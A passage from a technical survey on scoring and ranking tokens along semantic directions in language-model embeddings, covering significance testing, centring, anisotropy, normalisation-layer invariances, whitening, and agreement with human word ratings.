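Shuffling the seed words preserves their peculiarities, which random directions do not. For example, the seed words may all be adjectives about people. The researcher keeps the same words, assigns them to the two poles at random, and recomputes the direction. If random assignments separate other kind and cruel words as well as the true assignment does, that separation does not depend on which seed words are kind. Ten pairs allow 1,024 ways of swapping words within pairs, or 512 if a direction and its reverse count as one, so a computer can try them all.

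The comparison should exclude the seed words, because each one helped to produce the average direction. Suppose that ten pairs have nothing in common, so that their differences are all at right angles, and that the two words in each pair are also at right angles and equally long. Each positive seed word would still have a cosine of 0.22 with the average direction, which in GPT-J is 14 standard deviations above zero.

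A permutation test checks whether a ranking agrees with labels or ratings of words that did not serve as seeds. The researcher computes a measure of agreement, such as the difference between the mean scores of kind and cruel words, then shuffles the labels R times and counts the number of times r that the shuffled labels do at least as well. The p-value, the probability of such good agreement by chance, is

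p = (r + 1) / (R + 1)

Adding one counts the real labelling among the possible ones, so p is never zero. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses this formula, and in one test shuffles labels only among words of similar length, so word length cannot explain the result. Shuffling only among equally common words would do the same for frequency. If the researcher fitted the direction to ratings, they have to refit it after each shuffle so that the test accounts for overfitting.

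### Searching many tokens or directions

At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a search through 50,257 tokens unrelated to a direction would yield about 2,500 false hits. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If token vectors were spread evenly over all directions in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional space, the correction would raise the required cosine from 0.026 for one token chosen in advance to 0.074 for the whole vocabulary. Searching the whole vocabulary against all 732 directions in An and colleagues' catalogue would raise it only to 0.093, because the tail of the normal distribution falls steeply.

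Yamagiwa and colleagues show this effect by comparing the GloVe vector for "ultraviolet" with 300 axes, each labelled by the words that score highest on it. The cosine with an axis for biology was 0.142, with a p-value of 0.007. That would be convincing if they had tested only the biology axis, but chance alone should produce about two p-values that low among 300 axes. The cosine with an axis for space was 0.220, and its p-value was 0.02 after correction for the number of axes.

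Bonferroni is strict when you want a list of relevant tokens and can accept a few errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits on the list. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is its position, and accepts every token up to and including that one. The simulation with random directions needs no correction for the number of tokens because it records the highest score in the whole vocabulary for each direction.

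### Strong evidence and a small share

A cosine measures how much of a vector's length lies along a direction, but shares of length do not add up, whereas shares of squared length do. If a token vector t has a cosine of 0.1 with a direction u of length one, then

t / ‖t‖ = 0.1 u + 0.995 w

where w has length one and is at right angles to u. The squares of 0.1 and 0.995 add up to 1, so the direction accounts for 1% of the squared length and everything else for 99%. (Luisto's survey puts the share at 10%, which overlooks the squaring.) In 4,096 dimensions an average direction accounts for only 0.024%, so 1% is 41 times the average.

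A score may therefore be strong evidence of an association even when the direction accounts for very little of the token's embedding. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of tokens searched and the effective dimension. With an effective dimension of 1,430, a token chosen in advance has about a 1 in 13,000 probability of reaching a cosine of 0.1 by chance. But among 50,257 tokens, about four would reach it by chance.

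MW and JB found a case in which small cosines are very informative. They trained 26 linear probes on GPT-J's token embeddings, one for each possible first letter. A typical token's embedding points only "very slightly" towards the direction for its own first letter, and slightly away from most of the others. Yet the letter with the highest of the 26 cosines is correct for about 98.7% of tokens.

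## How do the origin and scaling of the space change the scores?

Cosine similarity measures angles at the origin, so it changes if the origin moves. Subtracting the centroid from every token embedding in GPT-J would lower the cosine between two typical tokens from about 0.75 to about zero, although the differences between tokens would stay the same. Stretching the space along some directions but not others also changes cosine similarity. A ranking of tokens therefore depends on the choice of origin and scaling as well as on the seed words.

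### An offset that all tokens share

Write each token embedding as t = m + r, where m is the centroid and r is the token's own part. In GPT-J, MW and JB measured a length of 1.716 for m and an average length of 1.003 for r. Suppose that two tokens are unrelated, so that their own parts are at right angles to each other and to m. Then

t₁ · t₂ = ‖m‖² = 2.94
‖t₁‖² = ‖t₂‖² = ‖m‖² + ‖r‖² = 3.95
cos(t₁, t₂) = 2.94 / 3.95 = 0.745

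If the two vectors' own parts have a cosine of ρ, the raw cosine is 0.745 + 0.255ρ. It therefore ranges only from 0.49, when the own parts are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. A cosine of 0.1 between the own parts is well above chance, but it raises the raw cosine only from 0.745 to 0.77.

Later layers also have an offset. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages each token's activations over many texts. In the early and middle layers of GPT-2, the distance from these averages to their centroid is about 0.8 times the centroid's distance from the origin. In the last layer, it is 0.3 times that distance. By the same calculation, unrelated tokens would have cosines of about 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 in the last layer.

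The offset differs between models, so the same raw cosine can mean different things in different models. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports average cosines between vocabulary tokens in several text-embedding models, with each token embedded as its own sentence. The average was 0.81 in instructor-large, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.26 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A cosine of 0.75 would therefore be unusually low in instructor-large but unusually high in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct.

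### What centring does to a ranking

Subtracting the centroid, or centring, changes the projection score on a direction d as follows:

(t − m) · d / ‖d‖ = t · d / ‖d‖ − m · d / ‖d‖

The last term is the same for every token, so the ranking by projection score does not change. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the token's vector, which centring changes by a different factor for each token. Take the direction (1, 0) and the centroid (1, 4):

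| Token | Vector | Projection | Projection, centred | Cosine | Cosine, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 7) | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Token A ranks first by projection score both times. By cosine it ranks first before centring and last afterwards.

In GPT-J, the centroid's offset from the origin makes cosine similarity behave much like the projection score. Most tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. If their differences from the centroid are perpendicular to the centroid vector, their distances from the origin range only from 1.94 to 2.04, so dividing by length hardly affects the order. After centring, these tokens' lengths differ by up to 22%, so dividing by length matters more. A few tokens lie very close to the centroid, the closest at a distance of 0.06. Centred cosine similarity removes the effect of length, so a token that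 barely differs from the centroid can still rank at the top.

A direction computed from opposites does not contain the offset, because

(m + r₁) − (m + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

The same holds for averages of such differences and for a difference of means, but not for a direction taken from "kind" alone, which points mostly along m in GPT-J. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) scored pictures of grey 3D objects on directions such as elegant–messy. They call subtracting the antonym essential for this reason.

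But the tokens still contain the offset. If the direction has a cosine of 0.05 with m, the offset adds about 0.04 to the cosine of every token in GPT-J. This is more than two standard deviations of a chance cosine, so a token with a positive score may be less kind than the average token. Centring fixes this by making the average projection zero. Linear probes with a constant term do not need centring, because the constant absorbs the shift.

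### Anisotropy and word frequency

Researchers call the uneven spread of vectors over directions anisotropy, but they have used the word for both the vectors' shared offset from the origin and their unequal variance around the centroid, which lowers the effective dimension. A spherical cloud of vectors far from the origin has a large offset but no unequal variance.

Common measures detect one or the other. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the average cosine of random pairs and the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For GPT-J's token embeddings the ratio is about 0.86, and its square is the cosine of 0.745 derived above. Both measures fall to about zero after centring. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also uses IsoScore, a 2022 measure that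 compares the variances in different directions and does not change when the mean shifts.

The history starts with word embeddings. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath found that all word vectors share a large mean vector and a few dominant principal components, which, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) summarises their result, encode word frequency rather than meaning. Their remedy, "all-but-the-top", subtracts the mean and then removes the top k components:

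t′ = (t − m) − Σᵢ (uᵢ · (t − m)) uᵢ

where u₁ to u_k are the components, each of length one. This improved results on language tasks. In 2019 Ethayarajh found anisotropy in the activations of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, across their layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that in several such models, one to three coordinates dominated the cosines between activations, although these coordinates were not the most important for the models' output. For example, suppose vectors have 768 entries, of which 767 are random with variance 1 and one is always 30. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 900 / (900 + 767) = 0.54. Centring removes an outlier that has the same value in every vector. If the outlier is 30 in some vectors and -30 in others, centring does not help, and whether two vectors have the same sign in that entry largely determines whether their cosine is positive. Timkey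 and van Schijndel recommended standardising, which means centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation.

Zhou, Ethayarajh and others showed in 2022 that, compared with human judgements, cosines between BERT's activations understate how similar frequent words are.

Later work has changed the picture of why embeddings are anisotropic. Researchers first thought that embeddings fill a narrow cone. But in 2021 Biś and others found that they spread almost evenly around their own centre, and that most of the anisotropy is a common shift away from the origin. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, report that a 2025 study traced this shift to Adam, the usual training algorithm. The gradient of the training loss for the unembedding vector of token i is

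(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where h is the final activation, pᵢ is the probability that the model gives the token, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Both the pᵢ and the yᵢ add up to 1, so the gradients of all tokens add up to zero, and plain gradient descent would leave the centroid where it started. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which differs between tokens. The updates then no longer cancel, and the centroid drifts.

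According to that study, the shift comes from the output table rather than the input table. GPT-J fits this account poorly, because it has separate tables and its input embeddings still have a large offset. Offsets in output tables are common, though. In GPT-2 small, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds an average cosine of 0.518 between an unembedding vector and the mean of all of them, so the average cosine between two random unembedding vectors must be at least 0.518², or about 0.27.

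Centring removes the shift that all tokens share, but not the effect of frequency, which differs from token to token. Frequency has its own direction. Park and colleagues computed it for LLaMA-2 from pairs of a common word and a rarer synonym, such as "bad" and "terrible", and the pairs gave similar directions. If a kindness direction has a positive cosine with the direction for common words, every common token gets a higher kindness score. Subtracting opposites prevents this only if the two poles are about equally common. Removing the top components may also help, but it removes any meaning they carry. More evenly spread embeddings do better on tests of text similarity, but *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites recent studies in which they did not help on every task.

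### Stretching the space

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1) are at right angles. If you multiply the first coordinate of both by 3, you get (3, 1) and (3, -1), with a cosine of

(9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8

Dividing the first coordinate by 3 instead gives -0.8. Yet a model that only takes dot products with these vectors need not change at all. If w is a vector of weights and A any invertible matrix, then

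(A⁻ᵀ w) · (A t) = w · t

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Stretching the embeddings and shrinking the weights to match leaves every output the same.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the consequences for recommender systems. Such a system has a table X of which users chose which items, and it looks for two smaller matrices A and B such that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of B serve as item embeddings. One common training objective is

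‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The training objective depends on the matrices A and B only through their product, so multiplying the columns of A by arbitrary factors and dividing the columns of B by the same factors gives an equally good solution with the same predictions but different cosines. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of factors makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

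Another common objective replaces the penalty with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which limits each matrix separately. This fixes the factors, so the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. In simulated data with 1,000 items in five clusters, item similarities differed greatly among three reasonable rescalings of the first objective's solution and the unique solution of the second. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

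*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes arbitrary cosine scores to the training objective rather than to cosine similarity itself. If training forces every embedding to have length one, the optimiser cannot rescale the space arbitrarily, because that would break the constraint. Models trained to match pictures with captions often have this constraint. Bouhsine concedes that giving vectors length one after training does not help, because arbitrary rescaling has already changed the angles between them. This defence does not cover language models, which learn their token embeddings through ordinary dot products.

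Bouhsine's proof also has a gap. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71) have length one and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps both lengths at one but raises the cosine to 0.5. Rescaling individual coordinates cannot keep every length at one when there are many vectors in varied positions, but the objective also allows transformations that mix coordinates. Apart from rotations, which do not change cosines, these transformations have n(n + 1)/2 free parameters, or 8.4 million for n = 4,096. Fixing the lengths of 50,257 token vectors cannot determine that many parameters, so the cosines could still vary if only one of the two tables is constrained, as in Bouhsine's formulation.

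*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the warning to any invertible transformation between two layers of a network. In a small digit-recognition network, Cain transformed the activations and compensated in the next layer's weights. All predictions stayed the same, but cosines changed by 0.13 on average, and about 1.6 of each activation's ten nearest neighbours changed. In an image classifier, a transformation that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the activations. Cain did not test transformers, and notes that their normalisation layers may restrict which transformations are possible.

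### What a transformer's normalisation layers permit

A transformer keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, for each position in the text. The sum starts with the token embedding, and each layer reads it and adds its own output. Before each reading, a normalisation layer rescales the vector. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which computes

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ √n x / ‖x‖

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and g is a list of learned factors, the gains. Since the gains only multiply entries, we can move them into the weights of the next layer.

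Suppose that we replace every vector x in the stream by Ax. The embedding table and the layers' output weights are easy to adjust, by multiplying them by A. When the next layer reads the stream, its weights can undo A, but the normalisation has already divided by the wrong length:

A⁻¹ (√n Ax / ‖Ax‖) = (√n x / ‖x‖) × (‖x‖ / ‖Ax‖)

Fixed weights can correct the last factor only if it is the same for every x, as it is when A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling. If A triples the first coordinate, the next layer receives (1, 0) at a third of its proper strength and (0, 1) at full strength, so no fixed weights can correct both.

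In a model with RMSNorm, then, token embeddings can't be stretched in the way that worries Steck and colleagues without changing the model's output. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses the freedom to rotate embeddings to compress models, and *DOTResize* (2025) notes that other invertible transformations do not pass through RMSNorm as rotations do. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains have to stay in the normalisation layer, only reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates remain possible. Rotations, reorderings and sign changes all leave cosines unchanged.

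The origin is fixed as well. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, points out that scaling RMSNorm's input leaves its output unchanged, but shifting the input does not. Subtracting the centroid from a model's input embeddings would therefore generally change the model's output. Centring is a step in the analysis, and the model itself uses the uncentred embeddings.

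GPT-2 and GPT-J use an older type, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out one direction, (1, 1, …, 1). Adding the same number to every entry of a token embedding doesn't change the output, even if the number differs between tokens, but it does change cosines. Before computing cosines for these models, a researcher should subtract from each vector the average of its own entries, which is different from subtracting the centroid.

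Unembedding vectors allow more. Write x̂ for √n x / ‖x‖, the final activation before the gains apply. The score of token y before conversion to a probability is

γ(y) · (g ⊙ x̂)

If we triple the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and divide the first gain by 3, all scores stay the same. Steck and colleagues found the same freedom in recommender systems. We can remove it by multiplying the gains into the vectors, u(y) = g ⊙ γ(y), and computing cosines between these. The origin is also arbitrary, because adding one vector β to every u(y) adds the same amount, β · x̂, to every token's score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Centring the vectors removes this second freedom.

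| Vectors | Changes that leave the output the same | Step that makes cosines unique |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, RMSNorm | Rotation, one scale factor for all | None |
| Token embeddings, LayerNorm | As above, plus a constant added to all entries of a vector | Subtract the average entry |
| Unembedding vectors in a separate table | Rotation, a factor for each coordinate, a common shift | Multiply by the gains, then centre |

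If the model ends with LayerNorm, the researcher should also subtract from each u(y) the mean of its own entries. If the model uses the same table for its input embeddings and unembedding vectors, rescaling one also rescales the other, so the only changes allowed are those also permitted at the input.

Scores for activations also depend on where in the model the activations are taken. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* shows that inside an attention head without position-dependent rotations, any invertible transformation of the key vectors can be offset by changing the query vectors. Cosines between keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They still describe the particular weights that training produced, but a researcher who wants to claim more should show that the cosines recur across training runs.

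### The causal inner product

A uniquely determined cosine may still be a poor measure of meaning. The ordinary dot product weights all directions of the space equally, and the training objective gives no reason to do so. Park and colleagues look for a better inner product. They start from the fact that the probabilities stay the same if any invertible matrix A transforms the unembedding vectors and A⁻ᵀ transforms the activations. They consider only the last step of the computation, and the normalisation layers rule out most of these transformations, but the question of which inner product fits the meanings of words remains open.

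An inner product generalises the dot product:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ M v

where M is a symmetric matrix that makes ⟨v, v⟩ positive for every vector except zero. With M = I it is the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", have directions at right angles. They call such an inner product causal. Its form follows in five steps:

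1. Let γ_W be the direction in which unembedding vectors differ when concept W changes, and λ_W the vector that we add to an activation to change W and nothing else. Adding λ_W changes the odds between two tokens that differ only in an independent concept Z by an amount proportional to λ_W · γ_Z. So this must be zero, while λ_W · γ_W must be positive.
2. If γ_Wᵀ M γ_Z = 0 for all independent concepts, the vector Mγ_W meets both conditions. With enough concepts to span the space, no other direction does, so we can set λ_W = Mγ_W.
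3. Assume that for a token picked at random from the vocabulary, the values of W and Z are uncorrelated. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, this means λ_Wᵀ Σ λ_Z = 0.
4. Put n independent concept directions into the columns of a matrix G, scaled so that ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩ = 1. Step 2 gives GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Step 3 then gives Σ = GVGᵀ, where V is a diagonal matrix with the variance of each concept across the vocabulary.
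5. If all these variances are 1, then V = I and Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹. Therefore M = Σ⁻¹.

The result is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v = (Σ^(−1/2) u) · (Σ^(−1/2) v)

The right-hand side is an ordinary dot product after multiplying all vectors by Σ^(−1/2). This multiplication whitens the vectors, which means that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. Using Park and colleagues' inner product is therefore the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and then using ordinary cosines.

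Whitening also removes the scaling problem. If a matrix A transforms all vectors, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the A's cancel in the formula. In the example with (3, 1) and (3, -1), suppose the vocabulary was evenly spread before the stretching. Its covariance matrix is now diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and the whitened inner product is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, the same as before the stretching.

The weak point of the derivation is step 5. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the variances, and they set them to 1 for convenience. The covariance matrix alone is not enough to rule out the ordinary dot product, because M = I would satisfy every equation in step 4 if the concept directions were the principal components of the vocabulary. Deciding between the candidates requires the directions of actual concepts.

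Park and colleagues computed directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, and most pairs were nearly orthogonal under their inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb forms overlapped with each other, and capitalisation overlapped with language pairs that involve English or German, which have their own rules for capital letters. But Golechha and others argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same near-orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence for this inner product, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway and whitening pushes directions apart.

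An intervention gives better evidence. Adding Σ⁻¹γ_W for the male-to-female direction to the final activation raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the probability of "King" relative to "king". The formula predicts both results. Near-orthogonality in high dimensions does not by itself explain the increase for "queen".

Whitening is also related to Haufe and colleagues' filters and patterns, because multiplying a pattern by Σ⁻¹ recovers its filter. If we whiten both the centred token vectors and d, their dot products rank the tokens in the same order as applying the filter Σ⁻¹d to the original vectors.

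### Whitening and human ratings

Kozlowski and colleagues scored 301 words on their 28 directions, before and after whitening the embeddings, and compared both sets of scores with survey ratings of the words. Whitening lowered the average correlation with the ratings by about 20%.

They attribute the drop to the overlap between related properties such as softness and kindness. Human judgements draw on this shared variance, and whitening removes much of it.

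Noise could produce the same drop in the correlations. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so a component with a hundredth of the variance of another ends up with equal weight. If the small components contain mostly noise, whitening amplifies it, and a direction estimated from only ten word pairs is especially noisy. Partial whitening, which uses (Σ + αI)^(−1/2) in place of Σ^(−1/2), could help distinguish noise from overlap between properties, because it equalises the large components but boosts the small ones less. If overlap is the reason, partial whitening should still lower the correlations, most of all for properties that overlap strongly with others.

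The two results are compatible because the studies had different aims. Park and colleagues wanted to change one concept in the output without disturbing others, so an overlap between softness and kindness is a problem for them. Their derivation also applies only to unembedding vectors and does not justify whitening a separate input table. Kozlowski and colleagues wanted scores that match human ratings, which contain this overlap. On this evidence, centred but unwhitened vectors are better for ranking token embeddings when the ranking should reflect how people see words. Whitening is more suitable for selective interventions on the output and for comparing tables whose coordinates may be stretched differently.

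## Do the rankings agree with human judgements?

Researchers can measure how well a direction's scores agree with human judgements by asking people to rate the same words and correlating the ratings with the scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the ratings that the scores account for. Most published correlations lie between 0.2 and 0.8, but some rankings match the human ratings almost perfectly and others don't match them at all.

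### Fifty-two rankings in a word embedding

Grand and colleagues paired nine categories, such as animals, cities, professions and first names, with properties that might describe their members, such as danger for animals. Most categories had 50 members. Of 153 possible pairings they chose 56, partly by their own judgement and partly from a survey about which properties suit which categories. For each pairing, 25 people in the United States rated every member on a sliding scale whose ends were labelled with the seed words that defined the direction. The researchers dropped four pairings, including cities by wealth, because the raters hardly agreed. For the other 52, they projected the members' 300-dimensional GloVe vectors onto the direction and compared the scores with the average ratings.

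With GloVe, the median correlation was 0.47, and the middle half of the correlations lay between 0.21 and 0.65. The correlations ranged from -0.15 for cities ranked by cost to 0.94 for first names ranked by gender. The median was lower for two other word embeddings, FastText (0.41) and word2vec (0.33), and for two older language models whose vectors depend on context, BERT (0.42) and ELMo (0.26).

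A few extreme members can produce a high correlation on their own, for instance if whales are at one end and mice at the other in both the ratings and the scores. Grand and colleagues therefore also computed pairwise order consistency, the percentage of pairs of members that the scores put in the same order as the ratings. Fifty members form 1,225 pairs, and a random ranking gets half of them right. One misplaced member affects at most 49 pairs, so outliers matter little. The median was 65%, so a typical ranking gets about one pair in three wrong. In 32 of the 52 pairings, both measures were significantly better than chance.

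Noise in the human ratings sets a limit, called the noise ceiling, on how well any ranking can agree with them. To estimate it, Grand and colleagues split the raters into two halves and compared the average ratings of each half. The median correlation between halves was 0.94, and the halves put 88% of pairs in the same order. Dividing each result by its ceiling raised the median correlation between rankings and ratings to 0.52, and the median share of pairs they put in the same order to 74%.

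The figure of 0.52 is slightly too high. In classical test theory, the highest attainable correlation is the square root of the reliability of the full set of ratings. A correlation of 0.94 between halves implies a reliability of 0.97 for the whole group, which puts the ceiling at 0.98. Corrected for this ceiling, the median is about 0.48. Noise in the ratings therefore explains very little of the gap between the typical ranking and a perfect one.

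Grand and colleagues also took the 32 significant rankings and removed the highest- and lowest-rated members, two at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and order consistency fell from 73% to 66%. Removing extremes lowers any correlation because it narrows the range of the ratings. If the ratings are normally distributed and the relationship is equally good throughout the range, cutting a tenth of the members from each end lowers a correlation of 0.61 to about 0.45. The directions therefore order the members in the middle about as well as expected from the full rankings.

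### Why one pole is not enough

When Grand and colleagues projected the same words onto only one end of each scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation dropped to 0.06. Order consistency was 53%, barely above chance. Using one end did worse than using both, even when they picked the end that fitted the ratings better for each pairing.

Write the vector for "big" as c + s, where c is the part it shares with "small", which subtraction would cancel, and s is half the difference between the two. An animal with vector t then scores

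t · big = t · c + t · s

The term t · c measures how well the animal's name fits with size words in general, which depends on things like how common the name is and what kind of text it appears in. This would not affect the ranking if it were the same for every animal, but "cat" and "ostrich" occur in different kinds of text. If t · c varies more across animals than t · s does, it largely determines the ranking.

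Bux and colleagues found the same problem with pictures. They ranked 3D objects using six vision-language models, which represent pictures and text in one vector space, and measured how well the models' rankings agreed with each other, but not with human ratings. With two poles, the average rank correlation between models was 0.36 for pairs such as elegant–messy and 0.14 for pairs that don't apply to a grey shape, such as loud–quiet. With one pole, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.21, so most of the agreement between one-pole rankings was unrelated to the property.

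Subtraction does not always help. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, ranked photographs by their similarity to text prompts. For age in one collection of faces, the best pair of opposite prompts reached a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true labels, compared with 0.67 for the best single prompt. For crowd size, single prompts did better in all three collections, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.32 for pairs in one of them. They tried 500 single prompts but only 100 pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

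### Tests on large language models

Kozlowski and colleagues tested the input embeddings of language models against a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The respondents rated words on scales such as soft–hard, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale. The researchers used 28 of the survey's 40 scales, dropping near-duplicates, scales with too few opposites to compute a direction, and scales on which answers varied too much, such as liberal–conservative. They then scored the 301 single-token words on these scales, using ten antonym pairs for each scale.

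In the Gemma 3 models, the correlations with the average ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed similar patterns but moderately weaker correlations, even though their largest models have 70 and 72 billion parameters and the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion. With 301 words, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so even 0.3 is far above chance. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 49% for a correlation of 0.7.

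These figures are not directly comparable with those for GloVe, because Grand and colleagues compared animals with animals, whereas the survey mixed words like "army", "puppies" and "chair". On a mixed list, a direction for kindness can do fairly well just by separating pleasant words from unpleasant ones, which helps less when ranking fifty professions.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with activations. They put each word into four prompts, such as "Tell me about army", and averaged the activations from a layer 30% of the way through a small model or halfway through a large one. This method also works for words that the model splits into several tokens, so they could use all 360 words in the survey, on 32 scales. In Llama 3, the correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8, and were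 slightly higher in the model with 3 billion parameters than in the one with 70 billion. The maximum is higher than with the embedding table, which suggests that later layers match human judgements better, but the two studies used somewhat different models, words and scales.

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, scored words using a language model's output instead of its vectors. They prompted the model with a word and compared the probabilities of pleasant and unpleasant words coming next. For 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness, GPT-2's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 or 0.85, depending on the prompt. An earlier method based on cosine similarity had reached 0.76. Hodel and colleagues chose pleasantness as the strongest emotional signal in language, which makes it a favourable case, so these correlations are not typical of other properties.

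### Why some properties fail

The results of Grand and colleagues vary by property and by category:

| Property | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, US states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
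| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, US states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Wealth | names 0.53, professions 0.53, US states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
| Cost | US states 0.02, clothing -0.09, cities -0.15 |
| Weight | animals 0.07 |

Grand and colleagues suggest that an embedding captures little about properties that people rarely write about, or that they describe inconsistently. The results for cost don't fit this explanation well, because people often write about the prices of clothes and the cost of living in cities. Such text may even distort the scores, since travellers look for cheap hotels in expensive cities, which puts "cheap" next to the names of expensive places.

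The results for intelligence fit a narrower version of the idea, in which a direction's success may depend on whether text applies the seed words to members of the category, rather than on how often it mentions the property. The seed words "smart" and "stupid" usually describe people. The direction works for names, sports and professions, which are all closely tied to people, and fails for animals, cities and states.

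Sonthalia and colleagues tested rankings of pictures using CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which is trained on pictures alone. Using directions fitted to labels, the CLIP models ranked one collection of faces by age with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.85 for DINOv2. For how far a head is turned to the side, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.44 for CLIP and 0.80 for DINOv2. CLIP could be better at ranking age than sideways turn because captions mention age more often. That wouldn't explain why CLIP also did better than DINOv2 at ranking heads by how far they tilt up or down, which captions presumably mention just as rarely as sideways turn. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that a property ranks well if it varies a lot in the training data.

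Agreement also depends on how much the items in a category vary. The best-known cities are nearly all large, so they differ little in size, whereas animals range from mice to whales. The top result, names by gender, benefited from a sample spread widely along the scale, since Grand and colleagues picked 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex names.

Bux and colleagues tested this explanation. For each type of object, they found the directions in which its embeddings vary most and measured how closely each semantic direction aligned with them. For pairs such as elegant–messy, models tended to agree more when alignment was closer (rank correlation 0.72). Models can therefore agree on a pair more for one type of object than for another. Their rankings from luxurious to cheap had an average correlation of 0.47 for jars but 0.10 for bookshelves.

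A narrow range cannot explain the failure for weight, because animals differ at least as much in weight as in size. Big animals are usually heavy, so the size direction, which ranks animals fairly well by size, should also rank them fairly well by weight. The vectors therefore contain much of the relevant information, but the weight direction does not capture it. Ambiguous seed words are a likely reason, since "light" also refers to lamps and sunshine, and "heavy" also describes rain and music. A similar argument applies to cost, which is related to wealth. The correlations for wealth are 0.52 for states and 0.37 for clothing, but both correlations for cost are about zero. BERT's median of 0.42 was no better than GloVe's, even though its vectors take context into account, which might be expected to resolve the ambiguity.

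A low correlation therefore doesn't show that an embedding lacks a property. It may only show that the researcher chose a poor direction.

### What agreement with average ratings validates

For names ranked by intelligence, the correlation with human ratings was 0.65. A name has no intelligence, so the raters must have drawn on stereotypes about people with those names, and the GloVe vectors contain similar stereotypes. For animals, whose intelligence scientists can study, the correlation was 0.08. Agreement with human ratings therefore validates a direction as a measure of what people associate with a word, whether or not the association is true. For professions ranked by gender, the ratings can't distinguish stereotypes from facts, because people's stereotypes about who does a job overlap with who actually does it.

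Comparing rankings with average human ratings also validates only associations that people share. Averaging hides differences between raters, and both Grand and colleagues and Kozlowski and colleagues excluded cases where people disagreed too much. All the raters in both studies were in the United States, so a direction that matches their averages may not match opinion elsewhere.

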